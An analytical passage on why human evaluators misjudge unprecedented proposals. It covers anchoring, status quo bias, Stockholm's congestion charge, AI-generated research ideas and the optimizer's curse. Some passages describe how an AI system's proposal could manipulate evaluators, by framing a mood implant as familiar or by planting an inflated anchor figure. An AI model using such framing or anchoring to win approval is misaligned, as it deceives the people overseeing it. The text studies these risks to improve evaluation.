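Chen, Whitfield and colleagues (2025) say in *Categorization and Aesthetic Preference* that earlier studies do not fully explain when typicality matters more than novelty and when it matters less. *The joint effect of typicality and novelty on aesthetic pleasure* proposes that typical products satisfy a need for safety and new ones a need to explore, so how much people value each depends on whether they feel safe or at risk. On that view, evaluators who are nervous about brain surgery would want the implant to look as ordinary as possible.

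An AI system could satisfy them without changing the outcome. It could describe the implant as "a hearing aid for feelings", which would make the proposal seem more typical, but life with the device would be just as strange.

First reactions to new designs can also change with a little effort. *Predicting Preferences for Innovative Design* (Carbon, 2015) describes a technique in which people rate products on 10 to 25 attributes before giving a final verdict. Participants were sceptical of innovative products at first. After the exercise, those with flexible attitudes preferred the more innovative product, while those with rigid attitudes still preferred the less innovative one. Carbon, who helped develop the technique, thinks it imitates months of everyday familiarity. That may be plausible for the look of a car, but answering a questionnaire about shared moods gives people little sense of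 what having them is like.

### Creative ideas under uncertainty

People often say they want creative ideas and then reject them. In *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012), Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo argue that uncertainty is one reason. They ran two experiments with just over 200 people in total.

The first experiment made some participants uncertain by telling them they might win extra money in a lottery. Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when different categories share a response key. The uncertain participants were relatively quick when creative words like "novel", rather than practical words, shared a key with unpleasant words like "vomit". But when asked directly, they were as positive about creativity as the other participants.

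In the second experiment, participants wrote an essay arguing either that problems have one correct solution or that they have several. Mueller and her colleagues expected arguing for one solution to make people less tolerant of uncertainty. Participants then judged an idea for a running shoe that adjusts its fabric's thickness to cool the foot and prevent blisters. Those who had argued for one correct solution showed more bias on the test and rated the shoe as less creative.

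The experiments were small, and implicit association tests give noisy results for individuals. Someone who rates a shoe as less creative might also still approve it. Some evidence does come from real decisions. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers score 150 medical research proposals and found that highly novel ones got lower scores. The researchers might have been biased against novelty, or the novel proposals might have been worse.

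Across three studies, *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty* (2026) found that uncertainty lowered people's appreciation of art at first, but that working out what a piece meant could turn that uncertainty into a source of pleasure. If an AI system explains its proposal well, the explanation might have a similar effect on evaluators. A good explanation can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also make evaluators feel that they understand an outcome when nobody does.

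### The first number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec studied how people price an unpleasant experience that has no market price. They played students a harsh, high-pitched sound through headphones, then asked some whether they would, hypothetically, listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Next, they asked everyone for the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. Students first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60.

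An *anchor* is a starting number that influences a person's later estimates. The students' prices were partly arbitrary, because they depended on the anchor, but also coherent, because nearly everyone wanted more money for a longer sound. In another experiment with several sounds and anchors, the first anchor had a lasting influence.

These students had already heard the sound and still had little idea what it was worth to them in cents, so experience alone may not remove the influence of an anchor. Evaluators of the implant would be in a worse position because they also lack the experience.

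Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the sound experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson replied that the new participants asked for such low prices that an anchor could barely lower them further, and that the results were consistent with the original. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li and colleagues found that anchors had a moderate effect on prices across many experiments. Anchoring is therefore probably real, but its effect may be smaller than the original study found.

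An AI system that writes a proposal usually supplies the first figure too. Suppose the implant proposal includes the sentence "couples will value the added closeness at +20". The evaluator from earlier, who would otherwise have put closeness at +10, adjusts downward from 20 and settles on +15. That is an increase of half, the same as the difference between 40 and 60 cents. Her expected value rises from +2 to +5:

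0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × (−20) + 0.2 × 0 = +5

Checking her answers for consistency would not reveal the problem, because she would still value a year of closeness more than a month, just as the students wanted more for a longer sound. Having evaluators write down their own figures before they read the proposal would help, although for an unprecedented outcome those figures might be arbitrary too.

Unlike an arbitrary anchor, a figure in a proposal may contain information. If the system has forecast similar cases well, evaluators should move towards its estimate of how often couples will quarrel. They have less reason to move towards its estimate of the value of closeness, since the system has no record of couples who shared moods.

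### Preferring things as they are

*Status quo bias* is a preference for the current state of affairs simply because it is current. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 with choices about investments, budgets and jobs. In 2021, Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the 1988 scenarios with 311 people. They found strong support for the bias in three scenarios and little in the fourth, which was about the colour of a car.

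The philosopher Felipe De Brigard looked for it using a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which a machine could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and philosophers have often inferred that people value contact with reality as well as pleasant experiences.

De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He told students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine, and asked whether they would like to leave. When the life outside was that of a prisoner, 87% chose to stay. When he said nothing about the life outside, 46% chose to stay, and when it was the life of a millionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. If most people cared mainly about reality, far more than half should have left for Monaco, and a preference for pleasant experiences should also have led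 them to leave. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real.

The study was small, and choosing to stay in the machine isn't necessarily a bias. A student who leaves would lose everyone she knows, or thought she knew, and she could reasonably care more about them than about Monaco.

The same reversal works for the mood implant. Suppose people had always felt their partner's moods, and an AI system proposed a device to block that sense. Many people who would refuse the implant today might also refuse the blocker, saying it would make spouses strangers to each other. This would suggest that their objection to the implant depends partly on what they are used to.

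Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in *The Reversal Test* (2006). It applies to proposals that would increase or decrease some quantity. For the implant, an evaluator could use it as follows:

1. She identifies the quantity that the proposal would change, which here is how much partners sense of each other's moods.
2. She asks whether increasing it would be bad overall. Suppose she thinks so and opposes the implant.
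3. She asks whether decreasing it would be bad too. Suppose she also opposes a pill that makes partners harder to read.
4. If both changes would be bad, the present amount must be better than anything somewhat above or below it. She has to explain why.
5. If she has no good explanation, she has reason to suspect that she is biased towards the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good explanations for preferring the present level of mood-sharing. One is that evolution may have set it, although evolution favours having descendants over having a happy marriage. Another is that changing it could require surgery and months of awkwardness, although the benefits could last for decades. The evaluator could also point to risk, which is a strong reply for an unprecedented outcome, because nobody knows what more mood-sharing would do, while couples already know that the present amount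 is tolerable.

Their *double reversal test* is meant to deal with some of these replies. Suppose a new virus is about to make people much worse at reading their partners' moods, and a weak version of the implant would exactly make up for the loss. Most people would probably accept it. Years later the virus dies out, and couples who keep the implant will read each other's moods better than people do today. If the evaluator thinks they should keep it rather than have it removed, Bostrom and Ord would say she has a strong initial reason to favour the implant even without a virus.

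The double reversal is less persuasive for the implant than in its original example, which concerned intelligence. By the time the virus dies out, couples have lived with the implant for years. They know what it is like, have arranged their marriages around it and may have come to value it because they adapted to it. An evaluator could consistently say that these couples should keep the implant and that we should not start using it. The thought experiment also includes people who have tried the implant, and real evaluators have no such people to consult.

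Other philosophers deny that preferring what exists is always a bias. G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that people have reason to cherish valuable things that already exist, and should not replace them just because something slightly better is available. Jacob Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) argues that some preferences for the status quo are rational for people who value existing things in this way. A couple might cherish the way they have learned to guess each other's moods and refuse the implant for that reason. This would not justify every refusal, because some existing things, such as loneliness, are not worth cherishing.

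The reversal test also needs a single quantity that can go up or down. Feeling a partner's anxiety directly may differ in kind from guessing it more accurately. If so, opposing both the implant and the pill would be no more suspicious than opposing two unrelated devices. The test therefore works best when a proposal offers more or less of something familiar, which proposals with unprecedented outcomes often don't.

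### Reactions to novelty made by AI

Being told that an AI made something can change how people judge it. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-expert readers rated AI-written poems above poems by famous poets, apparently because the AI poems were easier to understand. But readers gave a poem lower ratings when told it was by an AI, whether or not it was. Such a label could lower approval of the implant, while a simple and familiar style could raise it.

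AI systems may also offer less novelty than they seem to. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people configure. Over several weeks, the agents' posts became less varied and slightly more similar to those of other agents. In a brainstorming experiment that the paper cites, 94% of the toy designs people made with AI help overlapped in concept, while none of the designs people made alone did.

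If AI proposals converge in this way, evaluators will repeatedly see the same ideas in slightly different forms. This repetition might make a whole type of proposal feel familiar, even though nobody has experienced its outcome. Nanay notes that the experiments on art tested liking only for the pictures people had seen, but he cites an experiment in which seeing several faces made people like a composite of them. So far, there is little direct evidence about proposals.

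A minority of Moltbook agents stayed novel. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53, and found that users with more novel agents valued novelty more for its own sake. Users of typical agents also noticed the repetition but minded it less. All 11 interviewees were men with a personal interest in new technology. The study didn't measure liking or approval, but it is a reason to be careful about who judges AI proposals. If the volunteers who evaluate the implant mostly enjoy strange new technology, they may approve of it much more readily than the couples who would use it.

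### Which way each effect pushes approval

| Effect | Likely push on approval | When it may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Up for proposals people encounter often | Down after heavy repetition, or for things people already dislike |
| Inverted U | Up for moderate novelty, down for extreme novelty | Some people prefer one extreme |
| Typicality and novelty | Up for new proposals that look familiar | The balance may shift when people feel at risk |
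| Bias against creative ideas | Down when evaluators feel uncertain | A satisfying explanation may reduce the uncertainty |
| Anchors | Towards the first figure, whether high or low | Weaker in some replications |
| Status quo bias | Down before a change, up once it is in place | Some attachment to existing things is reasonable |

For the implant, most of these effects would probably lower approval at first and raise it as people got used to the idea, so approval could rise for years before anyone had received one.

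A bias that raises or lowers approval rates does not always make an approval less trustworthy. If wariness halved both rates for the evaluator who approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, she would approve 40% and 10%. With 30 good proposals in every 100, she would approve 12 good ones and 7 bad ones. Of her approvals, 63% would be good, the same share as without wariness, but she would miss 18 good proposals instead of 6. If familiarity instead added 20 percentage points to both rates, she would approve all 30 good proposals and 28 bad ones, so only 52% of her approvals would be good.

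## Approval before and after experience, compared

Evaluators can be biased in all these ways and still reach the right verdict. To find out how often they do, researchers need cases in which people judged something both before and after living with it. Such cases are scarce, and none involves anything as unfamiliar as the mood implant. For example, when Stockholm began charging drivers to enter its centre, London had been doing so for almost three years, and Stockholm's voters could have asked Londoners about it. If people misjudge outcomes that others have already experienced, they will probably do no better with unprecedented ones.

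### Stockholm's congestion charge

A congestion charge is a fee for driving in a busy area at busy times. After Sweden's 2002 election, the small Green party demanded a trial of one in Stockholm in return for supporting a Social Democratic government. The leader of the city's Social Democrats had promised voters not to introduce one, so the decision to hold the trial caused an uproar. The trial ran from January to July 2006, and drivers paid one to two euros each time they crossed the inner-city boundary on a weekday. The city held a referendum that September, and the charge returned permanently in August 2007.

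Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. Among those with an opinion, support changed as follows:

| Year | Situation | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge permanent | 65% |
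| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68% |

In the referendum itself, 53% voted to keep the charge. If approval after is the standard, the majority in 2005 was wrong.

Researchers could not have learned this by asking people later whether they had changed their minds. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of respondents who intended to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive that year, but in the 2007 survey only 13% said they had become more positive in 2006. People had apparently forgotten that they once thought differently, so anyone who wants to compare approval before and after experience has to record the earlier opinion at the time.

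Drivers misjudged their own behaviour too. Their answers before and during the trial implied that they would make, or were making, 5–10% fewer car trips across the boundary, but private trips actually fell by about 30%. A standard transport model was much more accurate, predicting a 16% fall in total traffic across the boundary during charging hours, when the actual fall was 20%. The model could draw on plenty of data about how drivers respond to prices and travel times.

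### Why support rose

Whether the voters of 2005 made a mistake depends on why opinion changed. Eliasson found that people's beliefs about the effects of Stockholm's congestion charge changed too little to explain the shift, although most commentators there attributed it to visible benefits such as the 30–50% fall in congestion. By 2010 and 2011, people's beliefs about the effects had fallen back to about their 2004 level, while support stayed high.

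Support also rose whatever people thought of the charge's effects. It went from a low of 63% to about 90% among those who saw large benefits, and from 35% to 77% among those who saw some benefits. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, so seeing shorter queues can hardly explain their approval.

*The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) gives four possible reasons why opposition to such charges fades. One is that people find the charge does less harm than they had feared. This fits the drivers who paid most often, whose support rose from 15% to 53%. However, support followed the same pattern among people without a car, who had much less to fear.

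Another of the four reasons is resignation. People see little point in opposing what they cannot avoid. In an experiment that Börjesson and colleagues cite, people were more positive about road charges if they believed the charges were certain to come. Resignation does not easily explain why support in Stockholm had already passed 50% in April 2006, when the charge was only a trial and voters would soon decide whether to keep it. It may explain more of the rise after the charge became permanent.

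Status quo bias would make people resist the charge before it starts and resist its removal afterwards. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, studied attitudes in four cities and concluded that this bias seems to cause the rise in support. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, reached a similar conclusion about Gothenburg, which introduced its charge in January 2013. They found that none of the change in attitudes there came from benefits being larger than people had expected. Stockholm is harder to explain this way because it had switched its charge off before the referendum, so people who only wanted to keep things as they were that day should have voted no. After seven months with the charge, though, many may have come to see it as normal.

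Eliasson's preferred explanation is that few people have a settled view of congestion charges, so they borrow one from something that seems similar, such as taxes or environmental protection. Before the trial, the argument was largely about a broken promise and whether driving was wrong, and 39% of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and 3% were positive. During the trial, 22% were negative and 42% were positive. Later the government set the revenue aside for a new motorway, and every party came to accept the charge. If Eliasson is right, some of the people who said no in 2005 were judging the politicians more than the outcome.

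How far to trust the earlier verdict depends on which of these explanations applies. Drivers who learned that the charge was less trouble than they feared had corrected a prediction error. Those who merely got used to it had no better grounds for approving in 2011 than for objecting in 2005. Both things probably happened, and the Swedish studies suggest that habit mattered more. A supporter of the charge can still argue that the later majority was right because traffic flowed better, but that argument relies on the traffic measurements, and the polls add little to it. If couples slowly came to approve of the implant, there would be no such measurements to rely on.

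### Gothenburg, New York and a tax in the laboratory

Approval can rise with experience and still fall short of a majority. In Gothenburg, attitudes toward the congestion charge improved after it began, but 57% of voters still rejected it in a 2014 advisory referendum, and the city kept it anyway. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, published around the tenth anniversary of Stockholm's scheme, reports that support was still rising in Stockholm but declining in Gothenburg. Whether people's earlier verdict looks mistaken can therefore depend on when researchers measure approval again.

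New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. A month earlier, voters across the state opposed the plan by 51% to 29%, according to Siena College's *Hochul Job Approval & Favorability Ratings Up a Little, Remain Negative* (2024). City voters seemed to change their minds after the charge began. The Hill's *New York support for congestion pricing rises as Trump moves against policy* reports that they opposed it by 56% to 32% in December and supported it by 42% to 35% in March.

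However, the pollster had changed its question. Its 2025 version contrasted the governor's defence of the toll with President Trump's demand to abolish it, and Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) suggests that some answers may reflect local opposition to Trump. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked city voters about the toll itself that March, they opposed it by 54% to 41%. In the same poll, they disapproved of Trump's action to end the toll by 49% to 45%. At least some New Yorkers evidently disliked the toll but disliked Trump's intervention more.

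Statewide support for the toll had slipped by the end of June, when Siena College (2025) found 37% for keeping it and 44% for ending it, compared with 39% and 41% in May. Many of these voters live hundreds of miles from Manhattan and have never paid the toll, so the statewide figures are little evidence of how experience affects approval. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%, with little effect on air quality or consumer spending. But these polls cannot show whether faster traffic changed anyone's opinion of the toll.

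In 2014 Todd Cherry, Steffen Kallbekken and Stephan Kroll published a laboratory experiment, free of party politics, in which people traded in a small market where purchases harmed other participants. A tax on purchases would have left the group better off, yet many participants opposed it at first. Opposition fell after a trial run. The experimenters knew how the tax affected everyone's earnings, so they could judge it independently of approval, and by that standard participants' initial view was too negative. Because the tax affected only earnings, the trial mainly corrected prediction errors.

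### New products

Companies ask people about products that do not exist yet, and marketing researchers have studied how reliable the answers are. They distinguish incrementally new products, which improve on something familiar, from "really new" ones, which let people do things they could not do before. In the 1990s, a film camera with a better zoom was incrementally new and a digital camera was really new.

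Steve Hoeffler reported in 2003 that people were less certain how useful really new products would be to them than less novel ones, and that their stated preferences for really new products were a poorer guide to their later preferences. It helped to ask people to imagine using the product before they stated a preference. This is encouraging for products like digital cameras, because people already knew what it was like to take a photograph and wait a week to see it. People evaluating the implant could also imagine using it, but they would have less relevant experience to draw on.

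In a 2008 paper, David Alexander, John Lynch and Qing Wang tracked people's buying intentions over time and found that people were less likely to follow through when the product was really new, which they called getting "cold feet". This shows that early approval of such products is unstable. But people who never bought the product didn't find out whether they would have liked it, so their decision not to buy was also made without experience and could have been a worse judgment than their original approval.

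In a 2005 study, Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust compared people's preferences for digital devices before and after use. People gave a lot of weight to the number of features beforehand and more weight to ease of use once they had tried the devices. As a result, they tended to choose devices that were too complicated for them. An evaluator reading the implant proposal could easily make the same mistake, because the list of twelve adjustable moods is appealing and she would not be the one adjusting them.

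### Research ideas before and after execution

When an AI system proposes a research project, experts can judge it both as an idea and as a finished piece of work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) arranged both judgments for 43 ideas about new ways of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had produced the other 19. Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored every idea as a written proposal.

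Si and his colleagues then recruited 43 researchers, let them choose topics, and gave each a random idea from those topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average carrying out their idea, and each wrote a short paper about the results. A panel of 58 experts scored the papers without knowing whether a person or a model had thought of the idea. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
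|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure. After they were carried out, they scored lower on every measure, although those differences were too small to be statistically significant with only 43 ideas. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores. On the overall scale, 5 means just below the standard of a major conference and 3 means a clear rejection.

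Reviewers' average verdict on the human ideas was about right, apart from the overall score. They were much worse at telling one idea from another. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation *r* means that the higher-rated of two ideas turns out better with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

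which is about 55% for the human ideas and 47% for the AI ones, so reviewers could nearly as well have tossed a coin. With so few ideas, though, these correlations are uncertain, and the true figure for AI ideas could plausibly be as high as 0.3. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, and that noise would hide some of whatever skill they had.

The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Beforehand, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and scored the idea on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. In the finished papers, they noticed weak results, missing comparisons with rival methods, and high computing costs, which were mostly problems they had failed to predict.

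Some of the AI proposals also called for more than the researchers could deliver. One relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six planned studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In at least one case, the human study had been a major reason the reviewers were excited about the idea. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

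Part of the drop may come from reviewers judging finished work more strictly than plans, or from tired researchers carrying out good ideas badly. Both would also affect the human ideas, whose overall score fell by only 0.6. A plausible explanation for the rest of the AI ideas' drop is that the model was better at writing attractive proposals than at predicting what would work. Newer models may have closed some of this gap, and the drop may be a different size in other fields, since all the ideas concerned prompting.

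*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, about half of which worked with AI. Human reviewers saw almost no difference in quality between the two groups, but GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals higher scores. The two kinds of team tackled the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between the questions may explain some of these results. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study cannot show whether the human reviewers or GPT-4.1 judged them correctly.

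Chen and colleagues also surveyed students before and after they worked with AI. The students rated it as more helpful than they had expected, but reported that it sped up their work less than they had expected. With only 19 students in the AI group, this is at most a hint that the same person can be too pessimistic about some effects of AI and too optimistic about others.

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for an easier way to evaluate ideas than carrying them out. They gave a model a research question and papers published before a cutoff date, then scored its proposal by how closely it resembled any paper that appeared afterwards. Experts compared 60 of the model's proposals with ones derived from published papers, and preferred the model's in 25 cases and the others in 25, with 10 ties. The team also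 carried out two of the model's proposals. Both beat existing methods, and one raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%.

Two successes are too few to estimate a success rate. The scoring method has a more basic problem for unprecedented proposals, because it rewards ideas that other researchers were about to have. An idea that nobody else would have thought of could get a low score whether it was brilliant or terrible. Wang and colleagues present the score only as a partial measure of quality.

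### What one other person's report is worth

People can avoid many of these errors by asking somebody who has had the experience. Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in 2009 with speed dates. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Some saw his photograph and a profile he had written, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The women who saw the other woman's report had about half the average error. In a second experiment, people predicted how they would feel after a peer evaluated them, and again predicted more accurately when they saw another person's reaction than when they saw the evaluation itself.

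Most participants had wrongly expected information about the event to help them more than a stranger's reaction to it. Evaluators who share this belief may think that a detailed proposal from an AI system puts them in a strong position to judge, because it gives them the equivalent of the profile and photograph at much greater length.

A first report would be worth even more for the implant, because evaluators start out knowing so little. Take the earlier evaluator, whose best estimate was +2 with a typical error of 20, which gave a 54% chance that the true value was above zero. Let that value now be what the implant is worth to the next couple. Suppose that couples typically differ from the average couple by 10 points, and that the rest of her uncertainty, about 17 points, concerns the average itself (17² + 10² ≈ 20²). One randomly chosen couple then tries the implant and rates it at +15.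 The squares of the two errors are about 300 and 100, so she should move 300/400, or three-quarters, of the way towards their rating:

2 + 0.75 × (15 − 2) ≈ 11.8

If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the next couple would benefit rises to about 81%. If the first couple had rated it at −15, the chance would have fallen to about 21%. Rereading the proposal could not give her as good a reason to change her estimate that much.

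But the first couple to report must have gone ahead without anyone else's report. Their report may also be a poorer guide than those in the speed-dating study, where both women were students who met the same man in the same setting. If the evaluator thought that volunteers were unusual, or that couples differed by much more than 10 points, she should adjust her estimate less.

### Errors in both directions

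| Case | Approval before | Approval after | Apparent error beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm's charge | 34% would vote yes in 2005 | 53% in 2006, 68% in 2011 | Too negative |
| New York's charge, city voters | 32% for, 56% against | 42% for, 35% against | Too negative, but another poll still found a majority against |
| Laboratory tax | Many opposed it | Fewer opposed it after a trial run | Too negative |
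| Devices with many features | Attractive | Less attractive after use | Too positive |
| Really new products | People intended to buy | Many did not buy | Unclear, as they never tried the product |
| AI research ideas | 5.4 out of 10 | 3.4 out of 10 | Too positive |
| Human research ideas | 4.6 out of 10 | 4.0 out of 10 | Slightly too positive |

Evaluators can't correct for these errors by being more generous or more sceptical about every proposal, because people were too hard on charges and taxes and too easy on gadgets and research ideas. This may be because the drawback of a charge is obvious from the start, while the flaws of an idea only appear when somebody tries it. The implant has an obvious drawback, surgery, and probably hidden flaws as well, so it is hard to guess whether evaluators would be too hard or too easy on it.

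The pattern may also come from which cases researchers could study. They can measure approval after experience only in cities that introduced a charge, usually against some opposition. If most residents had supported the charge beforehand, approval would have had less room to rise.

### Proposals that nobody tries

Stockholm's trial went ahead although most residents opposed it. Opponents had asked for a referendum because they were confident of winning, but the politicians scheduled the vote for after the trial. With support at 34%, a vote in 2005 would almost certainly have ended the plan, and nobody would have learned that two-thirds of residents would come to support it.

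Edinburgh voted on a congestion charge before trying one. About three-quarters of voters rejected it in February 2005, and the city dropped the plan. They may have been right, since the city and the scheme were different from Stockholm's, or they may have rejected something they would have come to like. Eliasson notes that attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, resembled those in Stockholm before its trial. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) also found much higher support in Stockholm than in cities without a charge, even after controlling for other influences. But surveys in cities without a charge can't show what residents would think after living with one.

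A *wrongful rejection* is a decision to turn down a proposal whose outcome would have been good. When people wrongly approve something, the bad outcome usually reveals the mistake, but a wrongful rejection leaves nothing to observe. The record of an evaluator's past decisions can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose that two evaluators each judge 100 proposals and approve 38, of which 24 turn out well and 14 badly. Their visible records are identical, but the proposals they rejected are not:

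| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals approved | 24 | 24 |
| Bad proposals approved | 14 | 14 |
| Good proposals rejected (unseen) | 6 | 50 |
| Bad proposals rejected (unseen) | 56 | 12 |
| Share of good proposals approved | 80% | 32% |
| Share of bad proposals approved | 20% | 54% |

Evaluator A is the fairly reliable one from earlier. Evaluator B is worse than chance, because she approves bad proposals more readily than good ones. She looks as good as A only because she had so many good proposals to choose from. Nobody could tell them apart without trying some of the proposals they rejected.

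People do not learn from a wrongful rejection if they never see what the rejected option would have done. In an experiment published in 2004, Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook had people play a computer game in which they chose whether to eat beans. Some beans gave them energy and others took it away, and players saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. They became better at recognising bad beans than good ones, because a player who mistook a good bean for a bad one avoided it and never discovered the mistake. The difference disappeared when the game showed the effect of every bean, eaten or not.

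Si and colleagues came close to doing this for research ideas by assigning them at random, regardless of score, so researchers carried out unpopular ideas as well as popular ones. We can therefore learn something about both kinds of mistake from their correlations. A funding agency could do the same on a small scale. If it paid for ten randomly chosen projects out of 62 it had rejected, and one succeeded, it could estimate that it had missed about six successful projects, though a sample of ten would make the estimate very rough.

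Few people would accept this method for implants or constitutions, because carrying out a randomly chosen rejected proposal could do serious harm. If regulators reject the first mood implant, probably no couple will ever have the experience that could show the regulators were wrong. Developers who then train an AI system on the regulators' verdicts would teach it to avoid similar proposals, even if the rejection was a mistake.

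## Why picking the most approved proposal favours mistakes

An AI system can draft a thousand proposals in the time an evaluator needs to read one. The obvious way to choose is to rate them all, perhaps with a reward model trained on human ratings, and keep the highest-rated one. But a proposal can get the highest rating because it is good or because evaluators overrated it, and the more drafts compete, the more overrated the winner tends to be. An evaluator's error rates, meaning how often she rejects good proposals and approves bad ones, may not reveal this problem if researchers measured them on proposals that nobody had selected for their appeal.

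### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (James Smith and Robert Winkler, 2006) examines people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated.

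Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 on average, even though that option is worth 0. With 30 such options, the highest estimate will be about 2 on average, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

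Real differences between the options reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a simulation with three options. When their true values were one point apart, people choosing this way would have found the best option 73% of the time and been disappointed by 0.54 points on average. When the true values were three points apart, they would have found it 98% of the time and been disappointed by only 0.07 points. The original paper had understated the disappointment for the one-point gap as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

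The curse can also lead people to the wrong option. A reader of Muehlhauser's article imagines ten closed boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. To label each of the others, someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference to the true number of coins. The highest of these nine labels reads 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins, so anyone who picks the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

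Suppose that an evaluator's rating *R* is the proposal's true value *V* plus an error *N*, called noise, which averages zero and is unrelated to the value. Suppose also that *V* and *N* both follow bell curves, and that value is measured relative to the average proposal, so *V* averages zero too. We want the average true value of all the proposals that get a particular rating.

1. Split *V* into a part that depends on the rating, *kR*, and a remainder, *V* − *kR*. Choose *k* so that the remainder is uncorrelated with *R*.
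2. The covariance of the remainder with *R*, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is var(*V*) − *k*(var(*V*) + var(*N*)). Here var is the variance, or the standard deviation squared.
3. This is zero when *k* = var(*V*) ÷ (var(*V*) + var(*N*)).
4. With bell curves, a remainder that is uncorrelated with the rating averages zero whatever the rating is. Only *kR* is left.

So:

expected true value = rating × var(value) ÷ (var(value) + var(noise))

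If there is any noise, the fraction is below 1, and a high rating overstates the value on average.

### Familiar and unprecedented proposals in one pile

Evaluators probably judge familiar proposals with much less noise than unprecedented ones. Suppose both kinds have the same average true value and a standard deviation of 1, but the noise in an evaluator's ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar proposals and 2 for unprecedented ones. An AI system submits 10,000 of each, and the evaluator approves everything she rates above 3.

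| | Familiar | Unprecedented |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction in the formula | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 |
| Proposals rated above 3 | 36 | 899 |
| Their average rating | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Their average true value | 2.7 | 0.8 |

About 96% of the proposals she approves are unprecedented. They have higher ratings than the familiar ones but less than a third of the true value, and about 19% of them are worse than the average proposal. Her ratings of unprecedented proposals are more scattered, so more of them land above 3 even if she has no preference for strange ideas.

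The figure of 2 is invented. It implies a correlation of about 0.45 between ratings and true values, which may overstate how accurate evaluators are. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out research ideas, the correlation between scores given before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas, although noise in the later scores may explain part of the difference.

### Discounting the ratings

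An evaluator who knows how noisy her ratings are can correct them. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' theorem to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand. In the example, she would multiply ratings of familiar proposals by 0.8 and ratings of unprecedented ones by 0.2. If she then approves only proposals with a discounted rating above 2, a familiar proposal needs an original rating above 2.5 and an unprecedented one needs a rating above 10. About 127 of the 10,000 familiar proposals would pass and probably none of the unprecedented ones. On average, the approved proposals would turn out as well as she expected.

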